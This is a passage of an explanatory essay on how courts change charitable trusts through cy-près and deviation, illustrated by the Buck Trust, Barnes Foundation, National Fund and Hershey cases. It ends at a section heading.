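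American judges can also read a donor's words closely. In a case Magallanes describes, Panthea Hopkins left her home to her church in 1899 as a house for the pastor. The church wanted to sell it and add the money to its general account. The court allowed the sale but made the church keep the proceeds in a separate trust for housing the pastor.

### An anti-slavery fund that outlived slavery

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to trustees, including the campaigners William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to fund books, newspapers and speeches that would turn the public against slavery. He left another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery, and $5,000 to campaign for women's right to vote, hold office and control property.

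Some of Jackson's heirs challenged the gifts. The Massachusetts judges struck down the gift for women's rights because they did not consider changing the law a charitable purpose. They upheld the anti-slavery gifts because the trustees could use them lawfully, for example to publish books or to feed and shelter the sick. Jackson had also written that the trustees should answer to nobody. The judges held those words void, reasoning that a donor who wants the permanence of a charity must accept public supervision.

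The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while the judges were still considering the case. The heirs argued that Jackson had wanted to free slaves, not to educate or feed them, so his purpose was complete. But he had hoped the anti-slavery board would become permanent and set no end point for its work, whereas he had wanted the women's rights board to last until women had equal rights. The judges also read the two anti-slavery gifts together as evidence of a wider wish to help Black Americans, many of whom still needed schooling and support.

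The court asked a master, an official who investigates such questions for judges, to draw up a plan. Four of the seven active trustees wanted part of the main fund to go to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper with a circulation of no more than 3,000. The paper was by then urging equal political rights for freed people and the impeachment of the president. The master preferred to give the whole main fund to an organisation that ran schools for freed people in the South, and the court agreed. The $1,049.90 left in the smaller fund went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

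Not all the trustees accepted this. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), four of them wanted to spend no more than $5,000 on the schools and the rest on winning the vote for Black Americans. They believed Jackson would have wanted the same if he were alive. The judges removed all four and added that they could not have approved the plan in any case, because its purpose was political. One of the four, Jackson's brother Edmund, denied in a surviving letter that the court had any right to decide where the legacy went.

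The four trustees may well have understood the founder better than the judges did, since he had chosen them himself and his will funded political campaigning. But courts can use cy-près only to move money to another charitable purpose, so they may be unable to approve the use closest to a founder's wishes.

### When the state dislikes the purpose

Elias de Paz left £1,200 to support a yeshivah, an assembly for the daily reading of Jewish law. According to Bentwich's *Anglo-Jewish Causes Célèbres*, the Attorney General personally supported the gift in *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), arguing that Jewish law was the foundation of Christianity. Lord Hardwicke, then Lord Chancellor, refused to enforce it. In his view, a court did not have to help establish another religion just because Parliament had stopped punishing people for dissenting from the established church.

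De Paz had shown a charitable intention, so the money went to the Foundling Hospital rather than back to his family. The hospital, a London home for abandoned children, was to use it to teach them the basics of Christianity.

Bentwich treats this as an application of cy-près and notes that de Paz had left the hospital a separate legacy. The Massachusetts judges in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* instead attributed the result to a royal power, exercised under the monarch's signature, to redirect charitable gifts that were illegal. The monarch could use it directly against the donor's wishes. The judges found it hard to see how such a power could exist in a republic, and held that their own court had only judicial cy-près, which follows the donor's intention. Other American judges had been slower to distinguish the royal power from the judicial one. Lopez quotes some who called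 the whole doctrine "odious" or "obnoxious".

Even a court that tries to follow the donor's wishes may have to drop terms the state no longer accepts. John Snell, who died in 1679, left land to pay for the education at Oxford of Scots who promised to become clergymen and return to Scotland. He belonged to the Episcopal Church, then Scotland's established church, but Parliament made Scotland Presbyterian after the Revolution of 1688. The courts kept using Snell's money for Scottish students at Balliol College. In 1744 Hardwicke confirmed a plan that no longer required them to become clergymen, and a century later the House of Lords rejected a challenge by Scottish Episcopalians.

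Snell's fund continued to support students after it lost its religious mission, while de Paz's money paid for the teaching of a different faith. The duty to stay near the founder's intention is therefore a real protection. However, it does not save a purpose that a legislature bans, because illegality is still a ground for cy-près and the ban can force a court to look for a new purpose.

English policy towards Jewish charities changed within a century. An Act of 1846 put them on the same legal footing as the charities of Protestant dissenters. In 1860 a judge applied the new rule to a gift for daily study at a Jewish house of learning in Poland, and upheld it, although the donor had died in 1821.

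### What the Uniform Trust Code changed

Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law completed in 2000. The Vermont General Assembly's *Cy pres* (2009) closely follows section 413 of the model. If a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, the court may redirect the property in a way that is "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". The trust does not fail, and the property does not return to the settlor or the settlor's successors.

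The word "wasteful" matters most when a fund has more money than its purpose needs. Suppose a trust for a village library grows to earn $50 million a year. The trustee can still run the library, so the purpose is neither impossible nor obviously impracticable, but spending all the income on it would be absurd. The latest Restatement, which Magallanes quotes, allows a court to redirect property to the extent that using all of it for the named purpose would be wasteful. According to the Restatement's commentary, a court may not redirect property merely because it could be put to better use. The trustee of the Buck fund in California faced this distinction.

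Section 413 also makes it harder for heirs to recover the property. Lopez explains that courts now presume a general charitable intention, and anyone who opposes cy-près must prove otherwise. The new purpose also no longer has to be as near as possible to the old one. Lopez thinks these changes favor the public's interest too much. He would have courts presume a specific intention instead, even though they would then refuse cy-près more often. He expects this clearer rule to reduce litigation.

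Magallanes wants judges to stop guessing at dead donors' preferences and thinks the Code does not go far enough. In one Hawaiian case, a woman had left a charity land for a park or educational centre, but the site was unsuitable. The charity and her heirs agreed to sell it and build a centre elsewhere. The probate court refused to approve the plan because it thought the plan fell outside her specific intention. An appeal court approved it, relying heavily on her daughter's evidence about what her mother would have wanted. The Code's presumption would not by itself prevent arguments based on what a donor would have wanted.

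Section 413 also limits gifts over to private people. Suppose a deed made in 2030 supports research into a disease and leaves the money to the founder's grandchildren if doctors eradicate it. The grandchildren take the money if that happens in 2045, but if it happens in 2060, a Vermont court may use cy-près to keep the money in charity, because at least 21 years have passed since the trust began. The Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* allows 50 years, so the grandchildren would still take the money there in 2060. A living founder can recover the property under such a clause no matter how much time has passed. These limits do not apply to a gift over to another charity, which Eason recommends partly because it gives the second charity a reason to make the first follow the deed.

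West Virginia departs further from the model. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Cy pres*, a court "shall" apply the power when a trustee or someone with a special interest asks and one of the four grounds exists, so it has less freedom to let a trust fail. This applies whether the founder's charitable intention was "general or specific", so heirs gain nothing by proving that the founder had a single narrow aim. The court also has less freedom in choosing the new use, which must fulfil that intention "as nearly as possible", a stricter standard than Vermont's.

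Outcomes under the Code are still hard to predict, despite its greater flexibility, because "impracticable" and "wasteful" are matters of degree and courts must often infer a founder's intention. Eason quotes a draft by the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, suggesting that courts "work backwards from the result they want".

### Purpose or administration

Deviation is easier to obtain because it leaves the purpose alone and does not require a general charitable intention. Under section 412 of the Code, as the Maine Legislature enacted it, a court may change how the trustee manages or distributes the property if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change will further the trust's purposes. The change must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. The court may also change purely administrative terms that have become impracticable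 or wasteful or that impair the running of the trust, even if the settlor anticipated the problem. *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412* contains the same two rules.

A court could use its power to change how a trustee distributes property to change the trust's purpose as well. FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 760. Trusts and Fiduciaries § 3/412* forbids a court to use deviation to alter a charitable purpose except where the cy-près section would allow it. Lopez cites a review finding that, in the past, some courts that did not recognise cy-près by name used deviation to reach the results cy-près would have produced.

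Sometimes it makes little difference which power a court uses. JD Supra gives the example of a deed that lets the trustee invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities, a restriction that has begun to undermine the charity's work. A court could lift the restriction under section 412, or under section 413 because the official comment extends cy-près to administrative terms.

The choice matters more when the founder may have cared about the means as well as the end. In the 1950s the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave Fisk University, a historically Black institution in Nashville, more than 60 paintings from the estate of her husband, Alfred Stieglitz. She wanted Black and white people to be able to discuss art together in the segregated South. Fisk later ran short of money and struggled to meet her conditions for displaying and maintaining the collection. As Magallanes recounts,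 the Tennessee Court of Appeals found that placing the art at Fisk was integral to her wish to bring modern art to Nashville and the South. If she had chosen Fisk only as a convenient place to store the art, moving it would have been much closer to an administrative change.

The same uncertainty could affect a trust holding shares in an AI company. If the deed requires the trustee to keep the shares so that their dividends fund medical research, a court might treat the ban on selling as administrative and lift it when the company declines. But if the stated purpose is to keep the company under public-spirited control, selling the shares would defeat that purpose, so anyone seeking the sale would probably have to satisfy the cy-près test.

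### Small, old funds

In nearly every American state, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act governs restricted gifts to existing charities such as universities. Its predecessor already allowed a court to release a restriction without finding that the donor had a general charitable intention, as a Colorado legal treatise on vLex explains.

The newer Act lets a charity change a restriction on a small, old fund without going to court. The model text covers funds worth less than $25,000 that are more than 20 years old, though states can choose other figures. The charity must decide that the restriction has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, then notify the attorney general and wait 60 days before acting. It must still use the money consistently with the charitable purposes in the gift document. A college could use this procedure to avoid the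 cost of a lawsuit over an obsolete $8,000 prize fund, but not to change a large endowment.

### The English test

English law allows a change of purpose sooner than the traditional test does. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can approve a cy-près scheme even if the original purpose is still possible. It is enough that others already provide for that purpose adequately, or that it is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the property. Other grounds include a purpose that uses only part of the fund, and an area or group of recipients that is no longer suitable.

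When judging whether a purpose is still suitable and effective, the decision-maker must consider the spirit of the gift and present social and economic circumstances. Suppose a donor left money in 1850 to cart clean water to a village that now has piped water. The trustees could still buy a cart and follow the donor's directions, so a strict judge applying the older test might hesitate to intervene. Under the Act, the piped water is a good reason to put the money to another use. The High Court considered Farrer's National Debt fund under the same legislation.

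The Act also requires the court or Commission, when choosing a new purpose, to consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purposes, and the charity's need for purposes that are suitable and effective today. The Act does not rank these considerations, so a decision-maker can accept a somewhat more distant purpose because it would work better now. That choice would be hard to justify under a rule of "as near as possible".

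In England, the Act obliges trustees to take steps towards cy-près when the case permits and requires it, so they cannot leave an obsolete purpose alone. They can sometimes act by their own resolution if the money came from a public appeal for a specific purpose that has failed or needs only part of what donors gave. For sums above £1,000, they need the Commission's written consent.

The older requirement of a general charitable intention can still apply in England when a gift fails before it takes effect. But since October 2022, a simplified section of the Act has let charities treat some failed gifts as if the donors had given to charity generally. It covers most single gifts of £120 or less, cash from collecting boxes, and money from donors the charity cannot find after agreed efforts. A court or the Commission can extend this treatment to larger gifts if returning the money would be unreasonable.

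An English trust can also change its purposes more than once. After a scheme has altered them, the Act treats the current purposes as the "original purposes" when someone proposes another scheme. That scheme must take account of how close the new purposes are to the current ones, and only the spirit of the original gift still connects the decision directly to the founder. Over several centuries, a series of modest changes could lawfully take a trust far from its deed.

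## Three attempts to change a trust: Buck, Barnes and the National Fund

Judges applied these tests in three disputes over large sums. A California judge refused to let the Buck Trust spend its unexpected wealth outside one rich county. A Pennsylvania judge let the Barnes Foundation move an art collection that its founder had wanted to keep in place. English judges ended the National Fund, which had been growing since 1928 to pay off the national debt, and sent the money to the government.

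### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow, lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, from 1935 until she died in 1975. Her will left most of her estate in trust to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". She had signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, and each limited the money to Marin (Dale, 1987, *The Buck Trust*). In each, she also named the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that made grants in Marin and four other Bay Area counties, to distribute the money.

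Most of the money was in 69,156 shares of Belridge Oil, a company her father-in-law had helped to found. The tax authorities accepted a value of about $11.7 million, or $170 a share. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) gives a lower starting value of $7.6 million, which works out at $110 a share and fits the range of $85 to $126 at which the shares had been trading. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $3,665 each, which made the trust's holding worth $253 million, more than 21 times the value the tax authorities had accepted. By early 1987 the trust had about $450 million and was one of the twenty largest foundations in the United States.

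Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the country. It had 227,000 residents, so the trust held almost $2,000 for each of them. Quimbee's *In re Estate of Buck* notes that federal law required the trust to pay out at least 5% a year, which would have been about $100 per resident. The San Francisco Foundation, the former trustee, recalls in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that it gave far more in Marin than in its other counties combined.

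The Foundation could try to loosen the restriction by using its variance power or by asking a court to apply cy-près. The variance power, which most community foundations have, was a clause in its governing documents that let it change the purpose of a gift without going to court. Mrs Buck's friend and lawyer, John Cook, testified that he had never known about this power and would not have recommended the Foundation if he had. Using the power required a unanimous vote of the committee in charge of grants. In January 1984 four members voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained. The Foundation treated the majority as enough authority to go to court for cy-près instead, and did so.

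The Foundation wanted to spend an unspecified part of the income in its other four counties after a three-year transition. It argued that the growth of the trust, Marin's wealth and the greater need nearby made the restriction to Marin "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs, and could hardly have done so. A year earlier its director, Martin Paley, had written that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the income available and would probably continue to do so for at least five years. A consultant hired by the Foundation had also concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

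Mrs Buck's general charitable intention was clear, because her will let a court choose other charities if her purposes ever became impossible. The case therefore depended on how broadly the court would interpret "impracticable". A legal memorandum written for the Foundation in 1979 had advised it that no American court had yet applied cy-près so liberally.

Supporters of the change also relied on what Mrs Buck might have wanted had she known how rich the trust would become. John Simon, a professor at Yale, said that most foundations spread their grants more widely when they have more money, and asked whether she would have wanted to be the one exception. Cook replied that she would have wanted the restriction whatever the sum. He also said that she and her husband had considered the shares their "crown jewel", worth much more than the market price, and had told him not to sell, which is some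 evidence that the rise would not have astonished her.

The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties, which left the Foundation trying to prove that its spending in Marin was inefficient. Its staff had to testify about the shortcomings of grants they had previously praised. Marin charities called the list of these grants a "hit list" and became much more determined to remove the Foundation as trustee. Paley later said he would have opposed the lawsuit if he had understood that it required such testimony, although the Foundation's lawyers disputed his account.

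After nearly six months, the Foundation dropped its request and resigned as trustee. Forty-six objectors who wanted money for other counties still pursued it, so Thompson had to decide. On 15 August 1986 he ruled that cy-près did not apply. He found that Mrs Buck had intended the trust for Marin "irrespective of its value". The trustee could still carry out her wishes there, and the prospect of doing more good elsewhere did not make that impracticable.

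The ruling has limited authority. Thompson was a trial judge and nobody appealed, so the higher courts never considered whether the law should change. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, including about $3.9 million for the losing trustee's lawyers.

Dale points out that Mrs Buck's restriction governed where the trustee spent the money, but not who benefited. A research centre in Marin, for example, could help patients anywhere. A new Marin foundation took over, and in 1987 the court held hearings on major projects for the fund to support. The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund* reports that 21 proposals competed on how well they would benefit "all humankind".

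A trust that holds shares in an AI company could also grow unexpectedly. A founder might leave shares worth $10 million to support schools in one city, and ten years later those shares might be worth $2 billion. Under Thompson's approach, the city would keep the benefit as long as its schools could put the money to charitable use. In a state that has adopted the Uniform Trust Code, the trustee could also argue that spending it all there had become wasteful.

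### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes was a self-made millionaire who began collecting modern art around 1912, when many people still thought it grotesque. He set up a foundation in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to teach art. His collection included about 180 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and 59 Matisses. In 1922 he signed an indenture (a formal agreement) with the foundation that set strict terms for running it after his death. He died in 1951.

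Barnes's indenture required the paintings to stay as he had arranged them in the Merion gallery. ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes Shaken Foundation* (2023) quotes a clause under which a picture could leave the collection only if it had decayed until it was worthless. This ruled out lending or selling the works as well as moving them. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage*, Barnes also specified that if the gallery could no longer support itself, an existing institution in or near Philadelphia was to take over its assets.

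The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005) reports that the foundation had spent its endowment by 1998. Its rules made it hard to earn more, because the gallery was out of the way and could admit few visitors. Years of lawsuits had added to its costs. A judge had already relaxed the ban on lending once, so that 83 paintings could tour the world.

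In September 2002 the trustees asked the Montgomery County Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, for permission to change the Barnes Foundation's rules. Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* describes the offer that led to the request. Three foundations (the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and the Annenberg Foundation) would help raise $150 million if the Barnes moved its gallery to Philadelphia, expanded its board from five trustees to fifteen and accepted other changes that would make it easier to run. GlobeSt's *Barnes Collection to Join Philly's Museum Mile* (2004) divides the sum into $100 million for a new building and $50 million to help sustain the collection.

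Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004, but before allowing the move he wanted proof that no smaller change would secure the foundation's future. He ordered the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million or more by selling a country property and art that did not hang in the gallery. Museums generally consider it unethical to sell art to pay running costs, but Ott wrote that this objection might have to "yield to the donor's expressed wishes" (quoted in Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*).

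After six more days of hearings, Ott approved the move on 13 December 2004. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reports that he found the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke and probably could not survive by selling assets alone. The new building had to reproduce the Merion gallery, with each work in its old position. The Merion site would keep the horticulture programme and house archives and a library. Ott also let the trustees sell art that was not on display, hold fundraising events and exhibit works from other collections.

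Ott's own words, as Goldman quotes them, show that he relied on deviation, although Art Law Report (2011), a legal blog, describes the ruling as an application of cy-près. The trustees had asked for relief under both. In January he approved the larger board because the old limit was "administrative in nature", and asked whether the move was "the least drastic deviation" that would stabilise the foundation. In December he found that the trustees had clearly shown "the need to deviate" from the indenture. He therefore treated the Merion site as a means of teaching art, not as part of the trust's purpose. The Tennessee judges who considered Georgia O'Keeffe's gift to Fisk University found the opposite, that where the paintings hung was part of the gift's purpose.

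Ott approved the plan despite doubts. He thought it might miss its fundraising targets once the excitement faded. He also recalled that the foundation had recently insisted it would never try to move the gallery, and wrote that "nothing could surprise us" about later requests.

Goldman lived near the proposed site and openly hoped for the move, but concluded that Pennsylvania judges were applying deviation far more permissively than state law allowed. Barnes's own instructions for what should happen if the money ran out add to the doubt. They show that he could accept another Philadelphia institution taking charge of the art, but they did not call for a new gallery with a larger board.

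The attorney general, the public's official representative, had supported the trustees. The judge rebuked the attorney general's office for failing to "probe, challenge and question" their case, according to Broad Street Review, which published sharp criticism of the move. A group of students could take part only in a limited way and had no right to appeal. No full party to the case opposed the trustees.

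Opponents tried to reopen the case in 2008. The Friends of the Barnes Foundation, a citizens' group, argued that nobody had told the judge about money the state had budgeted in 2002. Montgomery County offered a plan that it believed would keep the gallery solvent in Merion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008) reports that Ott dismissed both requests because neither the group nor the county had standing, the right to bring the dispute. In his view, speaking for the public was the attorney general's role.

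Challengers tried again, citing *The Art of the Steal*, a 2009 documentary, as evidence that the attorney general during the original case had not been neutral. In October 2011 Ott again found no reason to revisit his decision. The next year he ordered the challengers to pay $40,000 of the foundation's costs, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

The gallery opened in Philadelphia in 2012. In 2023, at the foundation's request, a judge let it lend a limited number of paintings to other institutions and temporarily display works outside Barnes's arrangements. ARCS's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules* found no sign that any opponent had standing to object. The ruling loosened part of the main concession made to Barnes in 2004, which was to copy the old gallery faithfully.

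### The National Fund

Gaspard Farrer's fund for paying off Britain's National Debt had plenty of money but no realistic chance of achieving its aim. His deed required the trustee to pay the fund to the National Debt Commissioners, the officials responsible for reducing the debt, once the fund was large enough. The trustee could pay over part of the fund sooner if "national exigencies" required it, but had to keep a substantial part for the main aim.

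Farrer expected a visibly growing fund to inspire other rich people to contribute. Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935, did so on a similar scale, leaving the fund more than £400,000. Few others gave much, and contributions stopped in the 1980s.

In 1928 the fund was worth £536,384 and the debt was about £7.6 billion, so the fund could have paid off 0.007% of it. By July 2020 the fund had grown to £512.2 million, but the debt had reached £2,004 billion, so the fund could still have paid off only 0.026%. If that share had kept growing at its average rate over those 92 years, the fund would have needed roughly another six centuries to pay off the whole debt. That estimate is optimistic, because later gifts had helped the fund grow.

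The economists who gave evidence to the High Court of Justice agreed that Farrer's hope had been reasonable in 1928. Britain was then running budget surpluses to repay its debt from the First World War, and past investment returns suggested faster growth than the fund achieved. The Second World War and a lasting change in policy then made success very unlikely. Governments reduced the debt in 39 of the 50 years before the First World War, but in only nine of the 50 years after the Second. By 2020 the experts considered the chance of success "vanishingly small".

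Descendants of the donors' families claimed the money. Besides arguing that the gift was conditional, they said that its purpose had been impossible from the start and that Farrer had no general charitable intention. In 2020 Mr Justice Zacaroli rejected both points. He judged the purpose by what people could reasonably have expected in 1928 and found that it had failed only later, after the money belonged to charity. The gift therefore did not need a general charitable intention, but he thought Farrer had one anyway.

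Zacaroli held that the main purpose was to clear the whole debt. Paying off only part of it would change that purpose, so the court could not treat the payment as an administrative matter and had to use cy-près. The trustee pointed out that clearing the whole debt was still theoretically possible, but the judge answered that the chance was too remote to matter in practice, and that following the deed would tie up the fund indefinitely while charity received nothing.

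He then had to choose between two uses for the money. The Attorney General wanted to pay it to the National Debt Commissioners at once. The trustee wanted a new grant-making body that could support any charitable purpose in the United Kingdom. By the time of the High Court's *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022), the fund held about £600 million and the national debt was £2,277.6 billion. The government was expected to borrow another £183 billion that financial year, so the fund would cover little more than a day of new borrowing.

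The trustee's expert, the economist Martin Ellison, calculated that the payment would save the government £5.6 million a year in interest. That would be enough to spend £1.19 more on each primary school pupil, or to cut value added tax, Britain's main sales tax, from 20% to 19.9997%. The trustee's barrister called the Attorney General's plan "a futile, symbolic gesture".

Zacaroli acknowledged that other charities could do a great deal of good with £600 million, but he did not think it was his job to find the best use for it. He found that two of the three considerations in the Charities Act, the spirit of the gift and closeness to the original purpose, favoured reducing the debt. The third, the need for a suitable and effective purpose, gave the trustee its best argument but did not outweigh the other two. Farrer had wanted to help free the country from debt, and even a small payment would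 do that to some extent.

The trustee also argued that such a long delay showed a wish to help future generations, which a permanent endowment could honour. The judge disagreed. Farrer had hoped that other donors would shorten the wait, and in any case the future he was saving for had arrived. A founder who wants later trustees to keep saving for people not yet born would need to make that aim much clearer.

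The Court of Appeal dismissed the trustee's appeal in November 2023. WTLR's *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024) summarises its reasons. The judges accepted that the payment would barely reduce the debt and that grants to charities could do real good. But Farrer had always meant the fund to be absorbed into the public accounts eventually, not to become a permanent endowment for charity in general. His deed already allowed early payments in an emergency, so the Attorney General's plan made his second choice the main purpose.

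The trustee has since handed over the money. On 9 January 2026 the government cancelled £607.4 million of its own bonds as a result, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Cancellation of Gilt Held in the Donations and Bequests Account* (2026). The cancelled bonds equalled about 0.02% of public sector net debt, which was £2.77 trillion in October 2025 according to Burnett's *100-year-old charity to close after transferring £600m* (2026).

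### Why the outcomes differed

The Barnes trustees, who were short of money, had a much better argument for changing their trust than the Buck trustee, who had a surplus. Marin County could go on receiving grants no matter how rich it was, but the Pennsylvania judge believed that the Barnes might close. For a trust that depends on one AI company's shares, a crash could therefore threaten the founder's terms more than a boom. The National Fund was solvent, but its deed set a target instead of supporting a continuing activity, and a target can become unreachable however well the trustee invests. A deed that required a trustee to save until the trust could pay every citizen a living income would have a similar weakness.

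The attorney general ended up on the winning side in all three cases. In the Buck case, the attorney general's office suggested in 1980 that Marin County might eventually have more charitable money than it could use, but by the trial it was defending the will. Its support was probably less decisive there, because the county, local charities and Mrs Buck's own lawyer also opposed the change. In the Barnes case, the attorney general's support left the trustees with almost no organised opposition in court. In the National Fund case, the Attorney General was a government minister asking for money to go towards the government's debt. That looks like a conflict of interest, but the plan was also the closer of the two plans to Farrer's deed.

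Outside money mattered only in the Barnes case. The three foundations offered to rescue the Barnes on condition that it move to a new site and triple the size of its board. Once the trustees had no other realistic source of funds, those conditions became part of the case for changing the indenture. Ott sensibly checked this by ordering an investigation of sales of property and spare art. A wealthy company could likewise offer to save a struggling AI trust in return for changes to its board. A reserve large enough to let the trustees refuse such an offer would protect the founder's terms better than another clause forbidding changes.

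The wording of a restriction also matters less than the restriction's connection to the gift's purpose. Mrs Buck and Barnes both tied their gifts to a place. Marin was part of Mrs Buck's purpose, because she wanted to support charitable work in that county. In the Barnes case, the judge thought the teaching could continue outside Merion. Farrer's deed included a lesser version of his aim, which the judges adopted when the full version failed. An acceptable second choice named by the founder is a more reliable guide for a court than guesses about the founder's character.

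### What famous cases leave out

Judges approved a change in two of these three cases, but three cases are too few to give a useful estimate of how often requests succeed. Even if the three had been picked at random, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 9% to 99%. They are also far from a random sample. They became well known because they involved huge sums or famous paintings, and because somebody objected.

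An ordinary request is more likely to come from a small charity with an outdated fund and no opponent. Goldman argues that the court system has a built-in bias towards granting deviation when nobody contests it. If that is right, disputed cases make founders' terms look safer than they are. A count of court rulings would also miss the many changes that never reach a judge, such as those the Charity Commission approves or those an American college makes to a small, old fund. Dale noted in 1987 that nobody knew how often community foundations had used their variance powers.

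The opposite error is also possible, because trustees who expect to lose may never ask. The Buck trustee failed after a trial that damaged its reputation, and it lost a fund of more than $400 million, which gave others a good reason not to try. A meaningful success rate would have to include uncontested requests, separate changes of purpose from changes in administration, and allow for trustees who decided not to apply.

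The Barnes ruling also does not reliably predict what another Pennsylvania judge would do. A charitable trust runs Girard College, a Philadelphia school for disadvantaged children, under a will from the 1830s. According to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2016), the trustees asked to suspend the boarding programme and the high school grades, and the Orphans' Court in Philadelphia refused.

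## Who can enforce a trust, and how attorneys general have used the power

Courts across the United States limit who can challenge a charity, as the judge in the Barnes case did when he turned away a citizens' group and a county. If trustees ignore the terms of a charitable trust, a single elected official, the state attorney general, often decides whether anyone will take them to court.

### Why a charitable trust has no ordinary plaintiff

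Beneficiaries of a private trust have good reason to watch the trustee, because they lose money if the trustee is careless or dishonest. They usually cannot sell their interest or easily dismiss the trustee, but they can sue. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) argue in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that the threat of a lawsuit is the main thing that keeps private trustees honest.

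A charitable trust has no individual beneficiaries like those who can enforce a private trust. A student who receives a scholarship from the trust benefits from it, but the law treats the student as a means of benefiting the public. The student generally has no right to sue if the trustee wastes the rest of the money.

The attorney general can sue to enforce a charitable trust. The Restatement of 1959 also allows a fellow trustee to sue, or someone with a "special interest" in the trust, meaning a stake that other members of the public do not share. A fellow trustee knows the most about what the board is doing, but may have voted for the decision being challenged.

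That list leaves out the settlor, who has given the property away. Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code lets the settlor sue to enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general. Klick and Sitkoff count 18 states and the District of Columbia that had adopted this section or a variant of it by August 2006, and cite court decisions in California and New York that also recognised donors' standing. The change adds a plaintiff who knows what the gift was for and cares about it, but a perpetual trust will have no living founder for most of its existence. A company that creates a trust may last longer than any person, but its managers will have little wish to enforce a trust meant to restrain the company.

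### The former pupils who could not sue

Milton Hershey, a Pennsylvania chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909 and set up a trust to pay for it. In 1930, former pupils and a former superintendent formed an alumni association at Hershey's direction.

Around 1990 the association began to believe that the trustees were diverting money from the orphans. It complained to the attorney general, whose office investigated, partly at the association's expense, and concluded that the trustee was not following the trust's intent. In 2002 the attorney general, the school and the trustee signed an agreement to change how they operated. Judge Pellegrini of the Commonwealth Court later described it as prohibiting conflicts of interest and other conduct that could harm the orphans. In 2003 the same three parties rewrote the agreement so heavily that they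 essentially cancelled it. The association asked the Orphans' Court to restore the 2002 agreement.

The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, but the Commonwealth Court reversed that ruling by four votes to three. The majority applied a test with five considerations:

- how extraordinary the trustees' acts and the requested remedy are
- whether the charity or its directors have committed fraud or misconduct
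- whether the attorney general is available and effective
- who benefits from the charity and how they are related to it
- any other circumstances particular to the case.

The majority cited the association's 70-year relationship with the school and the fall in enrollment while the trust held more than $5 billion.

Attorneys general from other states, including Massachusetts, Maine, New Hampshire and North Dakota, then joined the appeal. They urged the judges to keep the group of people who can sue quite narrow, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled unanimously against the 5,500-member association in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006).

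In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices reasoned that the association would neither gain nor lose anything from the outcome. The deed gave it no role and required pupils to stop receiving benefits once they finished school. In an earlier case, by contrast, the Catholic diocese of Pittsburgh could sue a foundation's trustees because the founder had given the bishop a part in choosing scholarship students. The justices also distinguished the alumni from a historical society that had shared a building with a chapel since 1918 and had given large sums to enlarge it. They called the alumni's concern "real and commendable" but found that the alumni had no comparable stake.

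Narrow standing is defensible because lawsuits use up charitable money, as the Buck case showed, and a famous charity could attract many critics. But the alumni were complaining about an agreement that the attorney general had made, and the justices told them, in effect, to take that complaint to the attorney general. The Commonwealth Court's third consideration would have let a judge ask whether the attorney general was doing the job, but the higher court's ruling prevented that.

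### How a school came to control a chocolate company

Hershey had no children, and in 1918 he gave the trust almost everything he owned. The gift included shares in his chocolate company then worth $60 million, and the public did not learn about the gift for five years. Other investors later owned most of the company, but a second class of shares gave the trust extra votes. By 2005 the trust held about 31% of the shares and 79% of the votes. Hershey shares made up 54% of the trust's $8.8 billion in assets and produced 43% of its investment income.

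The school's admission rules loosened over the same period. The original deed admitted only "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" between the ages of four and eight. Later amendments raised the upper age limit to 16, removed the racial restriction in 1970 and admitted girls in 1976. By then the school also accepted children who were not orphans but lacked adequate care from a parent.

The deed prohibited spending the trust's money on anything except the school, but in 1963 the trustees obtained a cy-près order that sent some of the money to a medical centre. The fund kept growing beyond the school's needs. According to a biography that Klick and Sitkoff cite, the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. When enrolment reached about 1,700, the trust still held more than $5 million for each child. The trust is exempt from the federal 5% payout rule for private foundations,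 and Klick and Sitkoff believe that Congress wrote the exemption partly with Hershey in mind.

### The attempt to sell in 2002

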